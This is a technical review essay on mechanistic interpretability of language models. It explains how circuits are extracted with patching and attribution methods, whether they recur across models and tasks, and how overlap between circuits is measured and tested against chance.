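# Classifying the circuits of language models and testing whether they recur

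## What a circuit is and what it means for one to recur

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, what procedure the network follows. In language models, much of this work consists of finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that causes one behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in a text or supplying the capital of a country. Researchers have mostly described circuits one behaviour and one model at a time. This leaves open whether circuits fall into a manageable number of types, and whether a circuit found in one model also occurs in others or each new model has to be analysed from scratch.

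### Inside a transformer

Most language models whose circuits researchers have traced are transformers. One unfinished sentence can illustrate how they work: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A reader would continue with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that has become a standard model to study in the field.

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds something to it:

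hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the vector at one position after layer l, aₗ is what the layer's attention heads add, and fₗ is what its MLP block adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. So any information that favours "Mary" has to reach the position of the final "to" by the last layer.

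Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve in each of twelve layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the work of a head can be separated into two parts. One part compares the current position with the earlier ones and sets how much the head attends to each. The other determines what the head copies from those positions and what effect the copy has. An attention pattern alone therefore does not show what a head does. A head at the final "to" might attend to "Mary" and add a vector that raises the logit of "Mary", while another head might attend to the same place and lower that logit. GPT-2 small has heads of both sorts.

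The MLP block in each layer transforms the vector at each position separately, with two matrix multiplications and a non-linear function between them.

This design affects how models can be compared. Heads in one layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a head's number within its layer is only a label. The residual stream keeps earlier outputs available, so a component in layer 2 can feed one in layer 9 directly. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The seventeenth number in one model's stream therefore has no particular relation to the seventeenth in another's.

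Individual neurons are often no easier to compare, because many of them have no single meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that each represent one interpretable property. A common explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition: a network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap a little. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

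### Removing and swapping parts

A head can attend to "Mary" without the prediction depending on that head, so researchers test for dependence by intervening on the model while it runs. In an ablation, they remove or overwrite a component's output and measure how much worse the model performs.

Researchers must choose what to substitute for a component's output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports noisy results on the Mary-and-John task from using zero, the obvious value, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output as a constant. The paper instead substitutes an average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name appears at that position, but not which name it is. Averages can mislead too. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability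 for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relays an example in which activations lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, where no real activation falls.

Activation patching avoids the problem by using an activation from a different input. The clean run uses the sentence above, with the answer "Mary". The corrupted run uses a near-copy whose answer is "John", such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". In a third run, the researcher feeds in one of the two sentences and replaces a single component's activation with its activation from the other. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for "Mary", while putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests how far that component alone can restore "Mary". Researchers usually measure the effect by the difference between the logits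 of the two names, since anything that raises both equally cancels out.

A known problem with tests of necessity is that ablating a head can do little damage even if the model relies on that head when it is intact. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the right name only when the heads that normally do so are ablated.

### What counts as a circuit

We can treat a language model as a graph, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a sparse subgraph that is causally responsible for a given behaviour. Ablating everything outside the circuit leaves a smaller model, and the circuit's faithfulness is how closely this smaller model's output matches the full model's.

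What counts as a node has changed over time. Olah and colleagues used features as nodes and the weights between them as edges. Wang and colleagues used attention heads as nodes and acknowledged that their definition was coarser. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts either definition. GPT-2 small has 156 nodes at the component level (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks), while a description in features can have far more. Two people can therefore publish quite different circuits for the same behaviour without disagreeing.

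The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the performance measure, the prompts, and the threshold below which they consider an effect too small to count. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the result can be highly sensitive to the measure and the threshold, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts is enough to change the circuit markedly.

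Two papers from 2026 differ somewhat on how serious this problem is. One of them, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), split four familiar tasks into 32 variants, extracted a circuit for each, and tested the circuits on one another's variants, where many failed. In all three models tested on the Mary-and-John task, there were pairs of variants where neither circuit worked on the other's variant, which suggests that the single task name covered more than one mechanism. Edge overlap was only slightly lower for pairs that failed both ways, with a median Jaccard index (shared edges divided by edges in either circuit) of 0.45, against 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways.

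*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), on the other hand, found a stable core of edges surrounded by noise. It tested five input conditions in five models from Pythia, an openly released suite of language models, with three independent extractions for each. Of the edges specific to one condition, between 87% and 93% appeared in only one of the three extractions. Of the edges common to all five conditions, 82% appeared in all three extractions in the smallest model, though only 57% did in the largest. When run alone, the common edges gave the correct token 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability that the full circuit gave it.

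These results are compatible. Some differences between circuits are differences in mechanism and others are artifacts of extraction, but a list of edges does not show which are which. The same uncertainty applies to any claim that two models have "the same circuit".

### The periodic table and the two forms of universality

The idea of classifying circuits goes back to work on image models. Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that features connect into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called all three claims speculative. The last is the universality hypothesis. Their evidence for it, which they called anecdotal, was that they had seen curve detectors and detectors of a change from coarse to fine texture, both simple features, in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1,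 VGG19 and ResNetV2-50).

According to the essay, if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could hope for a "periodic table of visual features" that they could observe and catalogue across models. If it was mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. The essay also allowed for intermediate cases, where only some lessons carry over between models.

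*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained models. It defines the in-between case, weak universality, as the claim that models share common principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

Their test case shows the difference well. They trained small networks to combine the elements of a finite group, a mathematical structure of which addition modulo 113 (clock arithmetic with 113 hours) is a simple example. To add a and b, a network can turn each number into a rotation, combine the rotations, and score every candidate answer c by

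2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is the correct sum. The whole number k sets the speed of rotation. Any k from 1 to 56 will do, and a network can use several at once, since their peaks coincide at the right answer. For other groups, matrices take the place of rotations and the scheme is otherwise the same. The networks learned this scheme consistently, across groups and across architectures. Which versions of it they used, how many, and in what order they acquired them varied with the random seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against the strong form, and Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a survey of the field, reached the same verdict largely on the strength of this experiment.

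It is a little early to extend that verdict to language. In clock arithmetic with a prime number of hours, relabelling the numbers turns any k into any other, so all 56 choices are equally suitable for the task and something arbitrary has to determine which are used. Nobody knows how often predicting text involves equally suitable choices like these. If it rarely does, strong universality could be nearly true for some language circuits even if it fails on the toy task.

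*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) uses "motif" for a low-level pattern that repeats within a network and "universality" for one that repeats across networks. One motif in image models is to detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then merge the two. Bereska and Gavves use "motif" for both sorts of repetition, which is convenient but hides the difference between them. A circuit that appeared exactly once in every model ever trained would be evidence of universality, while a small wiring pattern that appeared in twenty places in one model could be due to some quirk of that model.

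### Three ways for two circuits to be the same

Suppose two separately trained models both continue the sentence with "Mary". They could share a circuit in three senses, from the strictest to the loosest.

Two circuits can match by having *the same components*, meaning the same heads and MLP blocks, identified by layer and number. This criterion works well within one model, for comparing the circuits behind two tasks or one circuit at two points in training. It mostly fails between separately trained models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that a head's place within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models. The layer is less arbitrary, because layers run in order, but it can also differ between models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared versions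 of the smallest Pythia model that differed only in their random starting weights. Their ability to resolve ambiguous words developed very similarly, but the heads that mattered most were in different layers.

A circuit can recur in the sense that two models contain *the same roles, wired in the same way*. A role is the job one component does inside a circuit. For example, in an induction circuit, a head that attends to the previous token feeds a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Two models that both contain this arrangement share the circuit, wherever the heads are in each model. This is usually what people mean when they say that a circuit recurs. Testing for it requires someone to interpret the components, and more than one interpretation may fit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts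 from the finding that one circuit can have several explanations and one explanation can fit several circuits. It therefore compares families of circuits instead of single ones.

*The same input-output operation.* Both circuits return the name that the last clause does not repeat. GPT-2 small does this by finding the repeated name and suppressing it. Another model could in principle label each name as giver or receiver and pick the receiver. On ordinary sentences, the two models would give the same answers.

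Trott divides the question further, into five axes: function, position, the point in training at which a component appears, its relations to other components, and its region in weight space. Trott regards only function as probably indispensable; agreement on the other axes strengthens the case for recurrence. The answer can differ by axis. In Trott's study, heads that attend to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in nearly every model, but in varying layers. *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticizes the literature for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question, and results like Trott's suggest that the criticism is fair.

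### What can vary, and what a taxonomy would be for

The smallest change to a model is to retrain it with the same architecture and data but a different random seed, which produces a refit. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) asks whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads. One can also vary the training length, model size, training text, and optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). The largest change is to the architecture, for example from a transformer to a state space model, which stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state instead of attending to each of them.

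These comparisons can also be used to study inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system settle on one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. If refits from different random starts keep arriving at one circuit when others would have worked, the cause must be something the refits share. Bereska and Gavves mention biases built into neural networks as one possible cause and "natural abstractions" as another, meaning concepts so useful for describing the world that any learner would arrive at them. Changing the architecture while holding the data fixed is one way to start separating the two.

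A taxonomy would have more immediate uses for researchers. Much of the detailed work on circuits uses small models because large ones are laborious to analyze, and its value depends on whether the findings carry over to large models. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if they do not, the field should shift its effort to automated tools that can interpret large models directly. A catalogue of known types would also let someone studying an unfamiliar model check for familiar mechanisms before looking for new ones. It would also supply terms for comparing architectures that have no parts in common, since "copies the token that followed last time" describes an operation without mentioning attention heads.

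Trott argues that even if good automated tools could map each new model from scratch, researchers would still need a vocabulary for saying which models match and in what respect. Recurrence also matters to people who study a model to learn about the subject it was trained on. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease, where a circuit is not a definitive account of the disease until the same circuit has appeared in training runs from several different random starts.

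## Extracting circuits and choosing the unit of description

Researchers have to extract circuits before they can classify them, and the choices they make during extraction affect which types they can find. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a common workflow for finding circuits by hand. The researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that elicit it, and chooses a metric. The researcher then chooses a unit, such as whole attention heads or single neurons, and repeatedly patches activations, discarding whatever does not matter.

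### Prompts, metric and tests

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 41. If a corrupted prompt changes the first year to 1701, the model gives more probability to endings below 41. The metric is the total probability of the endings 42 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 41.

The two prompts line up token by token, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. The pair also determines which components the circuit leaves out. Both prompts should be completed with a two-digit number, so components that only detect this should produce about the same output in both runs, and swapping those outputs changes little. If the corrupted prompt were about something other than years, the circuit would probably include these components. Conmy and colleagues found that automated methods were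 very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompt.

The metric can be specific to the task, like the one above, or general. The usual general metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over all possible next tokens is from another.

A candidate circuit should then pass two tests. For sufficiency, the researcher measures faithfulness, overwriting everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted run. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put the result on a common scale:

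faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score on the metric, b is the full model's score on the clean prompts, and b′ is its score on the corrupted ones. A circuit that reproduces the full model's behaviour gets 1. To test necessity, the researcher ablates the circuit and checks that the behaviour breaks down, preferably more than it does after ablating a random set of the same size.

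### Removing connections one at a time

Since any component can feed any later one through the residual stream, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. ACDC (short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed, goes through them greedily. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component v it takes the incoming connections in turn, overwrites each with its corrupted activation, and deletes it for good if

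D(G ‖ H without the connection) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph at that point, D is the KL divergence between their predictions, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher τ usually gives a smaller circuit.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 connections. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and together they covered all five of its component types. The algorithm's main advantage is that it deletes a connection only after actually intervening on the current graph, so each test accounts for the connections already removed.

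ACDC needs at least one run of the model per connection, which becomes prohibitive for large models. Its result can also depend on the order in which it visits the connections, as it did in one of the experiments. A more serious problem for a taxonomy is that ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer. With the logit difference as its metric, it failed to recover the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of "Mary". Removing those heads does not lower the logit difference, so a catalogue built this way would lack a whole functional type.

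### Estimating all the scores at once

Attribution patching replaces the many interventions with an estimate. The gradient of the metric says how much it would change for a small change in some activation. Multiplying the gradient by the actual difference between the corrupted and the clean activation gives a rough idea of what a full swap would do. For a connection from component u to component v, edge attribution patching (EAP) computes

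(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(x)

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u in the clean and corrupted runs, and ∇ᵥL(x) is the gradient of the loss L (the metric with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of v, on the clean prompt x. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every connection in the model.

The weakness is that the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the clean prompt. If the loss happens to be flat there, the score is close to zero even when a full swap would change the output a lot. Hanna and colleagues therefore introduced EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over m points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

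(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

In this formula, x and x′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, so the model runs on blends of them. Five interpolation points were enough. The blends also allow KL divergence to be used as the loss. Plain EAP cannot use it because it takes the gradient at the clean prompt, where both the divergence from the clean output and its gradient are exactly zero.

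To turn scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues selected connections greedily up to a chosen number, then removed any component left without an incoming or outgoing connection. They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 connections. Unlike EAP, the other methods gave a high score to the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, without which little else works. On the Mary-and-John task, however, with logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods, EAP and EAP-IG, levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

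Relevance patching, or RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the multiplication used in attribution patching but replaces the unreliable gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes a score backwards through a network, using a rule for each kind of layer. Many of these rules treat the nonlinear part of a layer as a constant, such as the attention weights in an attention head or the scale in a normalisation layer. RelP needs only one backward pass, like plain attribution patching.

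Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked both methods against real patching on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention heads were smaller. RelP also requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture, which complicates comparisons between architectures because a difference between two circuits could come from the rules.

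### Attribution graphs

The methods described so far all need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out for EAP and its variants. Much ordinary text has no obvious corrupted counterpart. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works from a single prompt and uses features as its units.

The features come from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that, unlike a sparse autoencoder, is trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, with sparse features in between. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The largest one they built for an 18-layer research model had the same top prediction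 as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts.

That is too far from the original to explain it, so for each prompt they build a local version. It adds back the transcoder's error at every MLP output and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The output now matches exactly, and all direct effects between features are linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

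A = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is how active the source is and wₛₜ is the effect of one unit of that activity on the target. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input before the activation function. An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the behaviour explained.

One of their examples is an invented institution, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model correctly completes with "DAG". In the pruned graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the corresponding initials, which in turn lead to a feature that promotes "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one of the words, the features for its initial also became weaker. Interventions like this are necessary because a local replacement model can match the original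 model's output without using the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues report that most of their interventions agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

This method gives nodes that people can often interpret, and it can show several intermediate steps. It takes a lot of upfront work because someone has to train a transcoder for each model, though Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) extended the method to popular open-weight models. A limitation that matters here is that the method freezes the attention patterns, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

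### What each unit can and cannot show

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why heads attend where they do in induction circuits, the best-known type. RelP should have a milder form of this problem, because a component that only redirects a later head's attention receives no attribution for that effect. The heads that suppress the repeated name in the Mary-and-John circuit work this way.

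Other choices of unit rule out other types. Wang and colleagues patched only attention heads, so no MLP block could appear in their circuit. A circuit made only of MLP neurons cannot contain an induction head. If the unit is a whole MLP block, then a block that helps both to recall capitals and to add numbers is the same node in both circuits. Ameisen and colleagues say they avoided whole components because large ones have many unrelated roles.

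Smaller units separate those roles but can also split one role into many pieces. In the acronym example, three different features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three fed the same later features. The researchers merged them by hand into a "supernode" because they had found no automatic grouping method that worked in general. Even so, explaining a behavior can take far fewer features than neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

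Two circuits can look related when defined as sets of components but nearly unrelated when defined as sets of connections. In the comparison by Hanna and colleagues, circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small had a Jaccard index of at least 0.25 on components, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 on connections.

### Stable components, specific neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how the choice of unit affects circuits. They argue that a useful task circuit must be consistent and specific as well as necessary and sufficient. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same units matter from one prompt to the next, and specific if it differs from the circuits of unrelated tasks.

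The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3 4B. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

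For each task, Li and Subramani took 1,000 prompts and extracted a separate circuit Cᵢ for each prompt i, consisting of the top 10% of units by EAP-IG or RelP score. The task circuit S contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

For specificity, they ablated circuits and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. Write Δ(A, B) for the loss of accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit of task B. Then

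specificity gap = Δ(A, A) − average over the other tasks B of Δ(A, B)

A gap near zero means performance on a task drops about as much when another task's circuit is ablated as when its own is. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit rather than a random set of units of the same size and kind, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
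|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap (points of accuracy) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A circuit of components is stable from prompt to prompt but is not very specific to its task. Using neurons instead makes the circuit much more task-specific, but it then includes only a small part of what matters on any given prompt.

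The component result arises partly because a circuit can include nearly all of a model's MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components. Under EAP-IG, 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks on average, and the model has only 26 such blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so circuits like these could hardly have been specific. This does not explain the whole result, because attention heads made up between half and three quarters of the circuits in the two Llama models, and the specificity gaps under EAP-IG were still −0.6 and 0.2 points.

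Ablating random sets of similar components did nearly as much damage as ablating RelP's component circuits. This low necessity is a reason for caution about that column. The choice of ablation seems to matter less. When Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with activations set to their means instead of zero, the EAP-IG gaps became 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

They also looked for components specific to one task by taking pairs of component circuits and ablating the shared and unshared parts separately. Addition had such components: ablating those exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

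Li and Subramani tested sparse features, which researchers designed to have one meaning each, in Gemma 2 2B. They used publicly available sparse autoencoders with 425,984 features in total. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for components on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. So in this one model, features behaved much like neurons, although the feature circuits were about a tenth of the size.

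The Mary-and-John task suggests why. At least half the prompts shared 256 features, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. If so, the model could perform the same operation on "Mary" and on "Frodo" despite the low reuse of features, and a taxonomy would have to group feature circuits by what they do. One way to start is to cluster the per-prompt circuits instead of averaging them.

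The extraction method also made a surprisingly large difference. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped more, with a mean of 0.56. The Gemma models inflate the second figure, for the reason above, but excluding them does not reverse the comparison. In the Llama models, the two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.15 to 0.45 on a given task, while the EAP-IG circuits of different tasks averaged between 0.45 and 0.49. Comparing a published EAP-IG circuit from one model with a RelP circuit from another would therefore mostly measure the difference between the methods, even before accounting for the noise between repeated extractions with one method.

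### Whether shared parts mean a shared algorithm

Several earlier papers had taken overlap between circuits as a good sign for a taxonomy. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. In the second task, the model reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of the pencil. Among the top 2% of attention heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same.

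The two circuits also have similar steps. In both, some heads detect a repeated word (the repeated name, or "pencil"), and this determines what later "mover" heads copy to the output. The circuits differ in the middle step, where inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name in the name task, while "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right object in the colour task.

Li and Subramani mention two similar cases. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found that related tasks of continuing a sequence rely on a common sub-circuit. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found that similar string-editing operations have overlapping circuits, which they could combine to represent more complex operations. Li and Subramani object that the overlap in all three papers has two possible explanations. The tasks may use the same algorithm, or the model may need the shared components for almost everything.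 In their own results, addition and science questions also shared many components, though these tasks presumably don't use the same algorithm.

The objection is fair to the overlap figures, but I would not extend it to everything in the paper by Merullo and colleagues.

They patched only attention heads, whereas much of the overlap Li and Subramani found was in MLP blocks. They also noted that the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the name circuit, so circuits do not always overlap.

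Their best evidence comes from an intervention on GPT-2 Medium, which originally got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. The inhibition heads were active on this task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating it on the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This result would not be explained if the heads were merely components that the model needs for every task.

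Circuits for similar-looking tasks can also overlap just because the tasks share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that two tasks reused some of the same heads, but notes that both required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might only handle the answer. It advises against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Li and Subramani's results probably include another example. Under RelP, the circuits for the colour question and the science questions overlapped heavily, and all of these tasks are multiple-choice.

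Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), however, in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models and found little overlap, even among tasks that all concern the form of language, such as grammar. Their circuits specify connections as well as components, which may partly explain why their result differs from Li and Subramani's.

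Li and Subramani's specificity test treats common components as a defect, but they also argue that training may well favour operations that a model can reuse for many purposes, and that such reuse could be part of how models generalise. If so, the common components deserve study in their own right.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks had 17 components in common: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sends most of its attention to the marker that opens the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attends mainly to the content of the prompt, and on three tasks it favours the tokens that matter most: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic, and the names in the Mary-and-John task. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it favours the answer labels.

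The second head could plausibly be classified in a taxonomy as something like "collects the relevant items from the context", although we can't tell from attention patterns alone what it does with them. The attention sink is general-purpose in a much less interesting sense. The 14 MLP blocks could be either, and Li and Subramani left them for future work.

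## Testing whether two circuits are the same

All six task circuits in Llama 3.2 3B share 17 components, but this overlap doesn't show that the circuits work in the same way. Researchers have three stronger tests. In a transfer test, they run the circuit found for one task on another task. In an interchange test, they move internal activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes as it would if both runs used the same mechanism. In the third test, they write down the algorithm each circuit implements and check whether the two match. Each test takes more work than the one before, so most published comparisons stop at overlap or transfer.

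### Overlap and chance

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index. For circuits A and B, treated as sets of connections or of components,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a model has 1,000 connections and each of two circuits keeps 100 of them. If the circuits share 40, together they contain 160 different connections, so the index is 40/160 = 0.25. This is well above what chance would produce. Random sets of sizes a and b, drawn from N connections, share ab/N on average, which is 10 in this case. An overlap of 10 gives an index of 10/190, or about 0.05.

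Hanna and colleagues test whether an overlap could be due to chance with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random sets share exactly k connections:

P(k) = C(b, k) · C(N − b, a − k) / C(N, a)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Summing P(k) from the observed overlap upwards gives the probability of an overlap at least that large. In the example, the standard deviation of the overlap is just under 3, so an overlap of 40 is more than ten standard deviations above the average of 10.

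The Jaccard index expected by chance depends heavily on circuit size. For two circuits that each keep a fraction p of the model, it is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 when p is 10% but 0.33 when p is 50%. A published Jaccard index therefore means little without the sizes of the circuits.

This baseline also assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter a circuit, which is often wrong. Two random sets of 24 components from the 234 in Gemma 2 2B would share two or three. But two circuits made up of 24 MLP blocks each must share at least 22, because the model has only 26 such blocks. A fairer baseline draws random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the real circuits, like the random controls that Li and Subramani use for ablation.

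When two circuits differ in size, the index can hide the fact that one contains the other. If a circuit of 100 connections lies entirely inside a circuit of 400, their index is 0.25, the same as in the example above. Containment, the share of one circuit's connections that the other also has, is 100% for the nested circuit and 40% in the example.

### Why overlap cannot settle the question

Even circuits with a large overlap may not function alike. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the components in the hand-found Mary-and-John circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. Some units matter much more than others, but the index weights them all equally.

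They also took the circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each one on the other tasks. Across all pairs, component overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), but moderate overlap was a poor predictor of faithfulness. One circuit names the country that a capital belongs to, and another names the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"). Their components had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two versions of Greater-Than had a similar index, 0.64, but transferred well in both directions.

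A symmetric measure like the Jaccard index cannot predict different results in the two directions. Containment did somewhat better because it reflected that the category circuit is large and covers much of the others. But it overestimated the similarity of other pairs, including Greater-Than and the category task.

Low overlap is also inconclusive. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that still work when everything outside them is set to zero, penalizing the reuse of connections from a circuit they had already found. For the Mary-and-John task, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Other tasks gave similar results, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single privileged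 mechanism in the model.

Their results also allow a more moderate reading, in which the circuits share very few connections but those connections seem to matter a lot for accuracy. Chance would give about 46 shared connections, and the search found twice as many even though it penalised sharing. Removing the first circuit from the model lowered accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between the two names, although 93% of the second circuit was still in place. When Chen and colleagues intersected the circuits from repeated searches, the 11 connections common to all of them were enough on their own to answer over 90% of prompts correctly.

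That does not make it necessary. From those 11 connections they isolated three that reached 86.7% accuracy on their own. Searches that avoided all three failed on the whole task but succeeded when run separately on each of the two name orders.

Circuits can also diverge more when they have to reproduce less of the model's behaviour. With a different search method, Chen and colleagues found pairs with an index as low as 0.064 when the circuits only had to favour the right answer. When the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest index was 0.34.

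A head's number is arbitrary, so researchers comparing separately trained models have to match the components before they can compute an overlap. The twelve heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can be ordered in about 479 million ways. A circuit that uses three of those heads would share, on average, only 0.75 of a head in that layer with a randomly reordered copy of itself. Models with different numbers of layers or heads do not have the same list of labels.

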